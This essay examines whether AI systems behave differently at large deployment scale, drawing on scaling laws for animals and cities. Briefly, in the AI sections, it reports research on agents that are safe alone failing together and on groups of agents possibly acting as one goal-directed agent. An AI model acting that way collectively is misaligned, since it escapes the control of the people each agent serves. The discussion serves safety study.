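# Do AI deployments behave differently at large scale? The argument from complex-systems science

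## What does it mean for a system's properties to change with its size?

Complexity science studies systems with many interacting parts, such as cells, markets, cities and ecosystems. Its researchers have long argued that the properties of such a system change as it grows, so a large system doesn't behave like many small ones added together. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) illustrates this with hypothetical figures for highway traffic. 10,000 cars might cross a highway easily in 15 minutes, while 20,000 cars on it at once might need over an hour. Doubling the number of cars then more than quadruples the time, even though the cars and drivers are no different, because there isn't enough room between the cars.

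The claim matters for artificial intelligence because developers test AI systems on a small scale and then release them on a very large scale. A chatbot that answered a few thousand test questions may later answer millions a day, and software agents that developers tested one at a time may interact in large numbers. If AI systems also change with size, good results in small tests are weaker evidence about large deployments than they seem. Whether AI systems do change depends on the property, the kind of size and the mechanism in question.

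### The square-cube law

The simplest case comes from geometry. If the edges of a solid cube double in length, its surface area becomes four times as large, and its volume and weight become eight times as large. The cube then has twice as much weight per unit of surface area, though its shape and material are the same.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in *On Being the Right Size* (1926, reprinted 2007), applied this rule to animals. He began with a giant sixty feet high, ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man. The giant weighs a thousand times as much, some eighty to ninety tons, but the cross-section of his bones is only a hundred times as large, so every square inch of bone carries ten times the load. Because a human thigh-bone breaks under about ten times the human weight, the giant would break his thighs at every step.

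The same arithmetic applies to breathing and eating. A microscopic worm takes in all its oxygen through its smooth skin. A worm ten times as large in every dimension would need a thousand times as much oxygen but have only a hundred times as much skin. Past some size, an animal can't be an enlarged copy of a small one. It needs gills or lungs, and a coiled gut instead of a straight one. Haldane concluded that the higher animals are more complicated because they are larger, not the other way round.

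Relations of this kind are power laws, which have the form Y = aN^b, where N is the size of the system, Y is a quantity that depends on size, and a is a constant. The scaling exponent b determines how fast Y grows with N, so when N doubles, Y grows by a factor of 2^b. The amount per unit of size is Y/N = aN^(b−1), which falls with size if b is below 1 (sublinear growth), stays the same if b equals 1 (linear) and rises if b is above 1 (superlinear). Haldane gave no exponents, but they can be calculated from his figures, since b is the logarithm of the factor by which Y grows divided by the logarithm of the factor by which N grows.

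| Quantity (Y) | Growth in weight (N) | Growth in Y | Exponent b | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin area of an animal of fixed shape | 1,000 times | 100 times | 2/3 | sublinear |
| Brain weight, from cat to tiger | 4 times | 2 times | 1/2 | sublinear |
| Energy for a jump of a given height | any factor | the same factor | 1 | linear |
| Engine power that keeps an aeroplane in the air | 64 times | 128 times | 7/6 | superlinear |

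If an animal's skin area grows as its weight to the power 2/3, an animal twice as heavy has about 1.59 times the skin, and so about a fifth less skin per kilogram.

A power law is smooth. Doubling the size has the same proportional effect everywhere on the curve, so no point marks the start of something new. The giant's leg still breaks at a fairly definite height, because the load on the bone grows steadily while the strength of bone stays the same. This is one way to get a threshold, a value at which a small further change alters the kind of behaviour and not only its amount. When the variable is the number of members in a system, the threshold is called the critical size. Physicists call many such changes phase transitions, and the standard example is the freezing of water. Phase transitions are caused by interactions among the parts, not by an outside limit like the strength of bone.

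### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The best-known general statement of the idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Philip W. Anderson (1972) distinguished two hypotheses that scientists often conflate. He fully accepted the reductionist hypothesis that everything, including minds and bodies, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knows those laws could work out from them how the world behaves, because it breaks down at large scale and high complexity. Large collections of particles have properties that nobody finds by extrapolating from a few particles, and studying those properties requires new concepts.

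His main example is a series of increasingly large objects that obey the same laws. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms and negative charge at the nitrogen end. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the triangle, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A molecule in a steady state is therefore an equal mixture of both orientations and has no lopsided charge. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. No one had observed measurable flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, come in left-handed and right-handed forms that never turn into each other at normal temperatures. Some crystals have a lopsided charge that no natural disturbance would reverse within the age of the universe.

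The laws of physics treat both orientations alike, but the large object settles into one and stays there. Physicists call this broken symmetry. The rate of flipping falls with each increase in size along the series, until the largest objects flip so rarely that, for practical purposes, their behavior is different in kind from that of the smallest.

Anderson made two qualifications that writers who borrow his title tend to leave out. First, phase transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts. Three, four or ten particles whirling around each other have no well-defined shape, and an atomic nucleus only approaches the behaviour of a large body, so real systems of moderate size should show blurred versions of the textbook transitions. Second, he warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears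 in cultural and biological ones. AI deployments, with their users, companies and software, are surely closer to the cultural cases than to crystals. His physics can therefore motivate a search for size effects in AI, but it cannot replace the results of that search.

What he described is usually called emergence, a word scientists use loosely. Ross McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, finds no consensus on a definition. It takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. Graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, though both consist of carbon, because their atoms interact differently. Here, emergence means a property of the whole that its individual parts lack and that arises from how they interact.

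Under this definition, an emergent property need not be surprising or appear suddenly. McKenzie lists unpredictability and discontinuity among the features associated with emergence, but notes that no one has established either as necessary or sufficient for novelty. An emergent property also need not keep changing as the system grows. Gold's shine, for example, is absent in a single atom but the same in a gram and a tonne. Similarly, if groups of AI agents have emergent properties, the important change could come between one agent and twenty, with little further change between a thousand and a million.

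### Deployment scale and model scale

In writing on AI, "scale" usually means model scale, which is the size of one model and its training, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data and the amount of computation. Deployment scale is the number of queries, users, running copies or interacting agents for an AI system in use. An agent here is an AI model that takes actions in steps, with tools or messages, towards a goal. Lewis Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the boundary between agents and other AI systems is not sharp, and they reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

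The size of a model and the size of its deployment can vary independently. A company can offer the same model to ten people or ten million without changing its parameters, and a laboratory can train a very large model that nobody outside it ever uses. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances because software is easy to copy.

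A larger model is like a bigger animal, while a larger deployment is like a greater number of animals. Haldane calculated that five thousand mice weigh as much as one man but have about seventeen times his skin area. The square-cube law explains this difference between the mice and the man, but it doesn't make five thousand mice different from one mouse, because their total skin area is just five thousand times as large. Likewise, if copies of a model don't affect each other, their costs, answers and errors simply add up. A deployment can have a property that its individual copies lack only if something connects them, such as messages, shared data, a market or the people who use them.

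The word "emergence" has the same two uses. Hammond and colleagues note that some researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, which compares models by parameter count. They themselves use the word for behaviour that a group of agents shows but no single agent does, and they distinguish this from effects that simply add up. The electricity used by a million copies, for example, is not emergent in this sense because it is the sum of what each copy uses.

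### The argument for AI

Various writers have drawn a conclusion about AI from these general ideas. Their combined reasoning, applied to deployment scale, is as follows.

1. Before release, developers test an AI system on a small scale, with a limited number of queries and usually with one model or agent at a time.
2. After release, the same system operates on a much larger scale, with more queries, users and copies, and increasingly among other agents that react to it.
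3. Some properties of a system change with its size, and neither a study of its parts nor a trial of a small version need reveal the change.
4. Some of the properties that matter for the safety and usefulness of AI systems are of this sort.
5. Therefore good results in small tests do not guarantee good behaviour in a large deployment.

Ample evidence from physics and biology supports the general claim that some properties change with size. That evidence cannot show that the relevant properties of AI systems change in this way, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do. It therefore does not follow that a large deployment will behave differently, let alone worse. Hammond and colleagues allow that systems of many agents could turn out to be more robust than single agents.

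Steinhardt defended a version of this claim that concerns model scale. He defined emergence as qualitative change resulting from a quantitative increase in scale, and drew his evidence from the history of machine learning. In one case, the translation quality of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rose from 5 to 25 on a standard score as its size increased from 100 million to 400 million parameters. In another, small networks trained on artificial mathematics problems answered their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed on nearly all new ones. By a million steps, they were almost perfect on the new ones too. He inferred that future systems will show behaviour that no present trend predicts, and applied this to both the development and the deployment of AI. However, none of his AI examples varies the number of users, copies or agents, as the traffic jam example does.

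Steinhardt's evidence has also met with objections. Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported on Stanford researchers who dispute that language models acquire abilities unpredictably once they pass some threshold of complexity. Steinhardt had conceded that selection bias probably affected his list of examples. In *More Is Different for AI*, the series that includes his essay, he also argued that experimental findings generalise surprisingly far, so well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. Neither the objection nor the concession settles anything about deployment scale, because the number of users can grow while the model stays the same size.

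*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks (2024), treats both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, which cannot be understood by examining each component in isolation. According to the textbook's teaching material, a small system that works and is safe does not guarantee that a large one will work and be safe, because new properties can "switch on" as the system grows. The material recommends cautious growth, but adds that enlarging a safe small system is more likely to succeed than building a large one from nothing. On this view, small tests keep much of their value. The claim does not specify what grows, so it covers model scale and deployment scale equally and needs separate evidence for each.

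Hammond and colleagues offer the version closest to deployment scale. They observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Errors that are tolerable in one agent could compound in a network of agents. Even if all the agents are aligned in their sense, meaning that each acts according to the values and preferences of the person it serves, they can still produce a bad outcome together.

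They illustrate this with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The result supports the claim that agents which are safe alone may be unsafe together. It isn't evidence that many agents behave differently from a few, since the experiment had only two drivers and the conventions would clash with any number. The researchers also considered the more dramatic possibility that a group of advanced agents comes to act like a single agent with goals of its own, but wrote in 2025 that they knew of no example that posed an obvious risk.

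### Four ways in which size can matter

"Size matters" can mean four different things for a deployment, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Growth can give a rare event more chances to happen. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching such an answer, while a service that handles ten million queries a day would give about ten a day. The failure rate per query is the same in both cases. The number of queries alone produces the difference, even if the queries don't interact.

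The amount per member can also change smoothly as a system grows, just as larger animals have less skin per kilogram. In an AI deployment, the cost, errors or benefit per agent would then rise or fall steadily as agents join, and the total would scale with an exponent above or below 1. Geoffrey West's scaling laws for organisms and cities are the best-known claims of this type. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same exponent, so an exponent alone does not identify the cause.

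A threshold is harder for testers to deal with than a smooth trend, which they can at least extrapolate. A small amount of uranium can't sustain a nuclear reaction, but a large and dense enough mass can. If a population of agents has a critical size, even a careful test below that size may not reveal what happens above it.

Finally, growth can change who interacts with whom. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so each member of a large group can deal directly with only a small share of the others. Haldane gave an example from politics. In a Greek city, all the citizens could hear the same speakers and vote on the laws themselves, so Greek philosophers held that a small city was the largest possible democracy. Representative government later made democratic nations possible, and Haldane thought that broadcasting might one day return them to the Greek form. The limit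 thus depended on the means of communication as well as the number of citizens. The designers of an AI deployment largely decide which agents can message which others, so two deployments with the same number of agents may behave differently for that reason alone.

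## Why do large animals live differently from small ones?

Among mammals and birds, large species generally use less energy per gram of body than small ones. They also tend to have slower hearts and longer lives. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and two biologists attributed the difference in energy use to the geometry of blood vessels, and West later extended his approach to cities and companies. Researchers still dispute both the animal measurements and the blood-vessel explanation.

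### Kleiber's law

An animal's metabolic rate is the energy it uses per unit of time. To compare species fairly, biologists measure the basal rate, which is the rate of an adult that is resting, fasting and neither cold nor overheated. Max Kleiber, who did research on farm animals in California, published 13 such measurements in 1932, for animals from a dove to a steer. A power law with an exponent of 0.74 fitted them best, as Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*. Kleiber later rounded the exponent to 3/4, partly because 3/4 was easier to use on a slide rule. Kleiber's law is therefore

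B = cM^(3/4),

where B is the basal metabolic rate, M is body mass and c is a constant.

An animal with 100 times the mass needs 100^(3/4), or about 32 times, the energy. An animal with twice the mass needs 2^(3/4), or 1.68 times, the energy, which is 68% more. The often-quoted figure of 75% comes from mistaking the exponent for a percentage. With mass in kilograms and energy in watts, the constant c is about 3.4, so a 70 kg person at rest uses about 82 watts and a 30-gram mouse about a quarter of a watt. Per gram, the mouse uses seven times as much energy.

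Kleiber was arguing against a rule from 1838, when Sarrus and Rameaux reasoned that a warm-blooded animal must produce heat as fast as it loses it through its skin. By the square-cube law, energy use should then grow with body mass as M^(2/3). This exponent and Kleiber's give similar estimates for animals of similar size but quite different ones over a wide range of sizes.

| Increase in mass | Energy use if b = 2/3 | Energy use if b = 3/4 | Energy use if b = 1 |
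|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.59 times | 1.68 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 22 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 464 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

### Heartbeats, lifespans and cells

If energy use grows as M^(3/4), energy use per gram falls as M^(−1/4). The time an animal takes to use energy equal to a fixed share of its mass is then proportional to M/M^(3/4), or M^(1/4). Many biological times seem to follow this rule. *An intriguing take on complexity* (Banavar, 2018), a review of West's book *Scale*, lists lifespan and heart rate among them. *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (2021) contrasts the fast heart of a hamster with the slow heart of an elephant, which also fits the rule.

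If one animal is 10,000 times as heavy as another, the quarter-power rule predicts that its heart beats a tenth as often and that it lives ten times as long, so both hearts beat about the same number of times in a lifetime. Banavar notes that there are many exceptions, so the rule describes a trend across species but doesn't reliably predict the heart rate or lifespan of any one of them.

If cells were the same size in both animals, an average cell in the heavier animal would use a tenth as much energy as one in the lighter animal. But Ilker and colleagues report that while liver cells and red blood cells stay about the same size across mammals, some nerve and fat cells are bigger in bigger species. A bigger cell can use as much energy as a small one and still use less per gram.

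Planarians, a group of flatworms, are the clearest case of this. They grow when fed and shrink when starved, and one species follows the 3/4 rule almost exactly over a thousandfold range of mass. Energy use per cell barely changes over that range, but the cells of large worms are heavier because they store much more fat and glycogen. So in these worms, the exponent that West's group attributes to supply networks comes from energy storage.

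West, Brown and Enquist also used the law to explain why animals stop growing. Energy use rises as M^(3/4), while the energy needed to maintain the body rises as M. Maintenance therefore takes a rising share until nothing is left for growth. With an exponent of 1 or more, growth would have no such limit. With an exponent of 3/4, the rescaled growth curves of animals as different as a guppy and a cow fall on a single curve, but Ilker and colleagues got a similar match with exponents of 0.55 and 0.95. The growth data therefore support sublinear scaling in general, not 3/4 specifically.

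### The West-Brown-Enquist model

Brown, Enquist and West (1997) derived the exponent from the network of tubes that carries materials through the body. In a mammal, this network is the blood vessels, which branch repeatedly from the aorta down to the capillaries. The derivation has five steps.

1. Capillaries have the same size in every animal, and blood flows through them at the same speed. Each capillary then delivers the same amount of oxygen, so the metabolic rate B is proportional to the number of capillaries, N.
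2. The network fills the body. At each branching, one vessel divides into n smaller ones, which together must serve the same volume. Since the volume a vessel serves is proportional to the cube of its length, each smaller vessel is n^(−1/3) times as long as the one before.
3. Evolution has minimised the energy lost in pumping. In the large vessels, where blood moves in pulses, the model's answer is that the total cross-section stays the same at each branching. Each smaller vessel therefore has 1/n of the cross-section of the one before.
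4. From one level to the next, the number of vessels rises by a factor of n, the cross-section of each falls by n, and the length of each falls by n^(1/3). Each level thus holds n^(1/3) times less blood than the level before. Adding up all the levels of a large network gives a blood volume proportional to N^(4/3).
5. Blood is a fixed share of body mass, so M is also proportional to N^(4/3). Then N, and with it B, is proportional to M^(3/4).

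The arithmetic is easiest if each vessel divides into eight, though real ones do not. Each smaller vessel is then half as long and has an eighth of the cross-section. Joining eight of these networks to a new aorta makes a larger animal with eight times as many capillaries. The new aorta is twice as long as each old one and has eight times the cross-section, so it holds 16 times as much blood. The whole network also holds about 16 times as much blood as each old one. The larger animal is therefore 16 times as heavy but can use only 16^(3/4), or eight, times as much energy.

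Because capillaries are the same in animals of every size, an animal's energy use is proportional to its number of capillaries. Because blood is a fixed share of body mass, the argument can replace blood volume with body mass. The cube root in step 2 arises because the network fills a three-dimensional body. In a flat organism, the same argument would use a square root and give an exponent of 2/3.

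The rule about cross-sections matters most. In narrow vessels, where blood flows smoothly and friction dominates, the most energy-efficient design follows Murray's law instead. The radius then shrinks by a factor of n^(1/3) at each branching, and every level holds the same amount of blood. If the whole network followed Murray's law, the exponent would be about 1, and large animals would use about as much energy per gram as small ones. Their lower energy use per gram therefore depends on the large, pulsing vessels. The model doesn't apply to a system without a supply network, so anyone who extends it to cities or AI deployments has to identify one there.

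### Does the data rule out 2/3?

In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), Dodds, Rothman and Weitz took the old exponent of 2/3, based on surface area, as their default and tested whether the measurements ruled it out. For 357 mammal species of up to 10 kg, the best-fitting exponent was 0.668, which agrees with 2/3 and would be almost impossible if the true value were 3/4. For 398 bird species, it was 0.664.

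Large mammals fit neither 2/3 nor 3/4. The 34 species of 10 kg or more gave an exponent of 0.877, though the figure is uncertain with so few species. All 391 mammal species gave 0.710, and a standard test of the slope rejected both 2/3 and 3/4. A second test, which looked for leftover trends around the fitted line, rejected only 3/4.

The older data were weaker than their reputation suggested. Kleiber's five animals under 10 kg give an exponent of 0.667, and his eight heavier ones give 0.754. Samuel Brody's influential 1945 table listed 67 mammals, but 32 of the entries were artificial, and Brody had calculated most of those from earlier formulas. Dodds and colleagues found no compelling evidence for any single exponent, and they did not propose a 2/3 law to replace the 3/4 law.

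West's group continued to defend the quarter powers. *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004) reported an exponent of 0.749 for mammals living in the wild rather than resting in a laboratory. Part of the disagreement comes from the mix of species. More than nine in ten of the mammals that Dodds and colleagues used weigh under 10 kg, so a fit that counts every species equally mostly describes small mammals.

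The argument for an exponent of 2/3 is also incomplete, because heat loss depends on more than skin area. Among mammals up to about 10 kg, larger ones have better-insulating fur. Larger animals can also rest in colder air without using extra energy, down to about −30°C for a polar bear. Ilker and colleagues show that plausible values for these effects would change the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4. Heat loss alone therefore doesn't predict a particular exponent.

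### Does the derivation work?

Dodds and colleagues also checked the mathematics of the 1997 model and found that its conclusions did not follow from its stated assumptions. Minimising energy loss does not require the network to be fractal, meaning that it branches in the same way at every level. For pulsing blood, the equations were inconsistent and implied vessel walls of negative thickness. After reasonable repairs, they gave an exponent of 6/7, not 3/4.

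They also questioned whether the number of capillaries determines resting energy use, since not all capillaries deliver oxygen at once when an animal is at rest. Assuming the geometry from the start still gives the 3/4 exponent, and real blood systems are roughly fractal. But the model then describes a network that would produce the law, without showing that evolution had to produce that network.

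Kozłowski and Konarzewski objected in 2004 that animals use four or five times as much energy when active as at rest, so the supply network can hardly be what limits them at rest. Brown, West and Enquist replied that the critics had misread their paper and misrepresented their model. They argued that natural selection can favour efficient transport at rest and still leave room for less efficient bursts of activity. That is a fair answer, but it explains energy use at rest by the network's efficiency rather than its maximum capacity.

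A later version of the theory did not rely on the details of blood vessels. West, Brown and Enquist (1999), in *The Fourth Dimension of Life*, argued that fractal networks in effect give organisms a fourth spatial dimension. The surface of a four-dimensional body grows as the 3/4 power of its volume, just as the surface of a three-dimensional body grows as the 2/3 power. Dodds and colleagues found that the optimisation behind this version gives an exponent of 1 when its overly restrictive limits are removed. Painter (2005), in *The fractal geometry of nutrient exchange surfaces does not provide an explanation*, corrected other errors in this version and also got an exponent of 1.

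### The curve bends the wrong way

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The West-Brown-Enquist model predicts a perfectly straight line only for infinitely large animals. In a real animal, the narrow vessels follow Murray's law and add a second term, so that mass becomes

M = pB^(4/3) + qB,

where p and q are constants. The first term dominates in large animals and gives the slope of 3/4. In small animals the second term matters more, and the slope is closer to 1. The model therefore predicts a line that is steep for small animals and flatter for large ones.

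*Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (2008), by Savage and colleagues, calculated the size of this effect. With realistic values for the network, a straight line fitted to the model's predictions has a slope of 0.81, well above the 3/4 that the model is known for. The real data also curve, but in the opposite direction, with a steeper slope for large mammals than for small ones. The paper concluded that the model needed amending, the data analysis needed re-examining, or both. Savage had worked on the theory with West, so the result can't be attributed to hostility toward it.

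Dodds and colleagues had already seen the same bend, with heavier mammals having higher exponents. *Exploration of Network Scaling* (Briggs and Krishnamoorthy, 2018) summarises a larger analysis from 2010, in which Kolokotrones and colleagues found that a curve described the data better than a straight line. They also found that the model fits almost as well as the curve if the network changes gradually from one branching rule to the other, instead of at a single level. With that change, however, the model no longer predicts the same exponent for animals of all sizes.

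Other models produce the right bend in different ways. *A common origin for 3/4- and 2/3-power rules in metabolic scaling* (2015) starts from vessels that obey Murray's law and derives a slope that rises gently with body mass. The model's constants were set using only small animals, but its curve also matched the large ones. A simpler proposal adds a term proportional to M to one proportional to M^(2/3), and the sum looks like a 3/4 law over a wide range of sizes. Ilker and colleagues object to the usual interpretation of these terms as useful work and waste heat, because the measured rate is all heat.

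### A network without fractals

In 1999, Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo proposed a rival transport model that doesn't need fractal branching. Suppose a body is L units long in each direction and contains evenly spaced sites that all use oxygen at the same rate. The number of sites, and so the metabolic rate B, is proportional to L^3. Blood travels from the heart to every site, and the average distance is proportional to L. If each site needs an amount of blood in transit proportional to its distance from the heart, the total volume of blood is proportional to L^3 times L, or L^4. If blood is a fixed share of body mass M, then M is also proportional to L^4, so B is proportional to M^(3/4).

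The same reasoning gives an exponent of D/(D+1) for a network in D dimensions. River basins are a two-dimensional test, and Briggs and Krishnamoorthy report that a river's drainage area grows as its mass of water raised to a power slightly above the predicted 2/3. They point out that Banavar's group treated 3/4 as the value for the most efficient network. Less efficient networks would have lower exponents, which is consistent with the values near 2/3 for birds and small mammals.

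Dodds and colleagues saw a contradiction in this model. If the sites are the same size in every animal, body volume should be proportional to L^3, yet the model makes body mass proportional to L^4. Ilker and colleagues show that the model avoids this only if the sites are spread more thinly in larger animals. They also point out a hidden assumption that blood speed is proportional to the length of each vessel. So although this rival model is simpler than the fractal explanation, its assumptions are no better established. In his 2018 review, Banavar complained that West presented the fractal explanation as settled.

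### The evidence in 2026

The review by Ilker and colleagues finds a different exponent in Kleiber's law for each group of organisms, based on 7,095 measurements over 22 orders of magnitude of mass. Popular accounts, such as Smil's essay *Laying down the law* (2000), have instead extended the law to all of life, from microbes to whales.

| Group | Exponent | Share of variation in energy per gram that size accounts for |
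|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.73 | 79% |
| Birds | 0.66 | 84% |
| Cold-blooded animals | 0.80 | 42% |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 0.86 | 15% |
| Bacteria and similar cells | 1.11 | 3% |

Among single-celled organisms, size explains so little of the variation in energy use that it is doubtful they follow a power law of their own. Across all the groups together, energy use is roughly proportional to mass. A bacterium and an orca both use energy at a rate within about a factor of ten of the same average, roughly 0.004 watts per gram. Energy use per gram falls clearly with size among mammals and among birds, but hardly at all across life as a whole.

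Theorists are still proposing new derivations. Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, attributes the exponent of 3/4 to how pulse waves pass through branching arteries, and argues that the 1997 derivation fails under its own assumptions. The two derivations are more alike than Marchesi suggests, since West's group also got 3/4 from the pulsing vessels. Like the old derivation, the new one fits small animals poorly. It predicts an exponent of about 0.9 for small mammals, while Dodds and colleagues measured 0.668 for mammals of up to 10 kg.

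Ilker and colleagues conclude that no theory of metabolic scaling has been conclusively validated, and suspect that different mechanisms may be at work in different groups. Whichever theory is right, larger mammals and birds use less energy per gram, since this follows from an exponent of either 2/3 or 3/4. The exact exponent matters more for extrapolation. For a mammal 10,000 times as heavy as the one measured, the two exponents give estimates of energy use that differ by a factor of more than two.

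## Do cities and companies follow scaling laws too?

After his work on animals, Geoffrey West turned to cities, which also depend on branching networks of roads, cables and pipes. He, the physicist Luís Bettencourt and three other colleagues asked whether a large city is a scaled-up small one, much as he took an elephant to be a scaled-up mouse. They reported in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) that many urban quantities follow power laws, some with exponents below 1 and others above 1. A larger city has less road per person, as a larger mammal uses less energy per gram, but more wages, patents and crime per person. The group knew of no biological equivalent for these increases.

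### The 2007 data

The group collected figures for whole countries, mostly the United States, with some for China, Germany and the European Union. Where the data allowed, they defined a city as a labour market, an urban core plus the surrounding districts that send many commuters to it. For each quantity, they plotted each city's total against its population on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The table gives some of their results with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is calculated from the exponent.

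| Quantity | Place and year | Exponent (95% interval) | Change per person if population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | US, 2002–2003 | 1.23 (1.18–1.29) | +17% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | +12% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | +9% |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | none |
| Household electricity | Germany, 2002 | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) | none |
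| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | −9% |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −15% |

The group sorted these quantities into infrastructure (exponents near 0.8), individual needs (near 1) and the products of social life (about 1.1 to 1.3). Exponents can differ within a group. For example, the intervals for patents and wages don't overlap. The researchers also acknowledged that cities have no simple counterpart to the quarter powers of biology. *Urban Scaling Laws* (Ribeiro and Netto, 2024) describes a collection of more than 550 measurements from 70 papers, in which three similar groups centre on about 0.85, 1 and 1.15, with considerable spread around each.

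West's derivation for organisms assumes that evolution has minimised the energy lost in transport. But in German cities, the energy lost in electricity cables grew faster than population, with an exponent of 1.11, and the group concluded that the supply network was not optimal. Bettencourt and West still suggested in *A unified theory of urban living* (2010) that network dynamics like those of organisms produce the savings in cities. If so, the explanation has to work for networks that have not been optimised.

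### What an exponent of 1.15 means

If a city's output grows as its population to the power 1.15, a city with twice the population of another has 2^1.15, or 2.22, times its output. Dividing by two gives 1.11, so output per person is 11% higher.

Many accounts give the figure as 15% instead. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) wrote that productivity per person rises by 15% with every doubling of population, and called this the "15% rule". *Universities Scale Like Cities* repeats the figure. It comes from subtracting 1 from an exponent of 1.15, which works only for small changes, such as a 1% rise in population, which raises output per person by about 0.15%. A 15% rise per doubling would need an exponent of 1.20. The 2010 paper estimated an exponent of 1.126 for the output of US metropolitan areas, which gives a 9% rise per doubling.

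Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024) warn against this misreading in a footnote to *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*. The error grows as the cities being compared differ more in size. With an exponent of 1.15, a city of five million has twice the output per person of a city of 50,000. If output per person rose 15% with each doubling of population, it would have two and a half times as much. The same mistake occurs with infrastructure, where an exponent of 0.85 means 10% less per person when population doubles, not 15%.

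### More people, more contacts

The usual explanation for the exponents above 1 is that people in larger cities have more contacts. Ribeiro and Netto show that many of the proposed models fit one formula,

Y = gNk,

where N is the population, k is the average number of contacts per person and g is the output from each contact. If k and g are the same in every city, output is simply proportional to population. If everyone met everyone else, k would grow in proportion to N and the exponent would be 2. Real exponents are much nearer 1, so contacts per person would have to rise only slowly with size.

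In a later model, Bettencourt proposed a reason for the slow rise. If a person covers the same amount of ground in daily life in any city, and the area of streets and other infrastructure grows as N^0.85, then the number of people per unit of that area grows as N^0.15, and so does the number of people each resident meets. Multiplying by N residents gives total output an exponent of 1.15. When a city doubles in population, its infrastructure grows 1.80 times, so density and contacts per resident both rise by 11%. The same crowding therefore accounts for both the smaller street area per person and the extra output, and the exponents for infrastructure and output add up to 2.

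Mobile phone data support the first part of this explanation, since Ribeiro and Netto report that people in larger cities have more phone contacts. The data don't show that those contacts produce the higher wages. They say that almost all researchers attribute the exponents above 1 to human interaction but haven't agreed on the underlying process. One rival model gets similar exponents by assuming that the chance of contact falls with distance. Others include influences from outside the city, such as commuting or the migration of creative people. If those models are right, a city's exponent depends partly on its neighbours.

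### A faster pace of life, and growth that must keep accelerating

In West's theory of organisms, biological times lengthen with body size because energy use per gram falls. The 2007 paper applied the same reasoning to cities. If a quantity grows with population N as N^b, the rates of the processes behind it should change as N^(b−1), so life should speed up with city size when b is above 1. The most direct check was walking speed, which rose with population across cities around the world with an exponent of 0.09, or about 6% for each doubling. A b of 1.15 would imply about 11%, so the prediction matches the direction of the change but only roughly matches its size. The paper also cited higher rates of crime and disease, but their exponents are among those the theory is meant to explain, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

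Bettencourt and colleagues then adapted the growth equation that West's group had used for animals. A city's resources, Y_0 N^b, pay for the upkeep of its residents and for adding new ones. If upkeep costs R per person and each new resident costs E, then

dN/dt = (Y_0/E) N^b − (R/E) N.

The first term on the right is what the city could add with all its resources, and the second is what upkeep takes away. What follows depends on b:

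- If b is below 1, upkeep catches up with resources and growth stops at a maximum size, as it does in animals.
- If b equals 1 and resources exceed upkeep, the city grows exponentially.
- If b is above 1 and the city starts with a surplus, the surplus per person keeps rising. Growth is then faster than exponential, and the population would become infinite at a finite date.

A population cannot become infinite, and the researchers argued that resources would run short before that date. The city would then stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation changed the constants in the equation and started a new cycle. The time before a city needs its next innovation shrinks roughly as N^(1−b), so with b at 1.15, a city ten times as large has about 29% less time. For a large city, the researchers put this time at a few decades.

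The paper's main evidence was New York, whose population grew in successively shorter bursts that an exponent of 1.09 fits well. One city's history is weak support for a general law, especially since the equation's constants can be reset at the start of each cycle. The equation also assumes that an exponent measured by comparing cities describes how one city changes as it grows. The dispute later centred on that assumption.

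### Companies

In its only sentence about companies, the 2007 paper suggests that its conclusions about cities very likely apply to corporations too, and that this might explain why continuous growth requires ever faster cycles of change.

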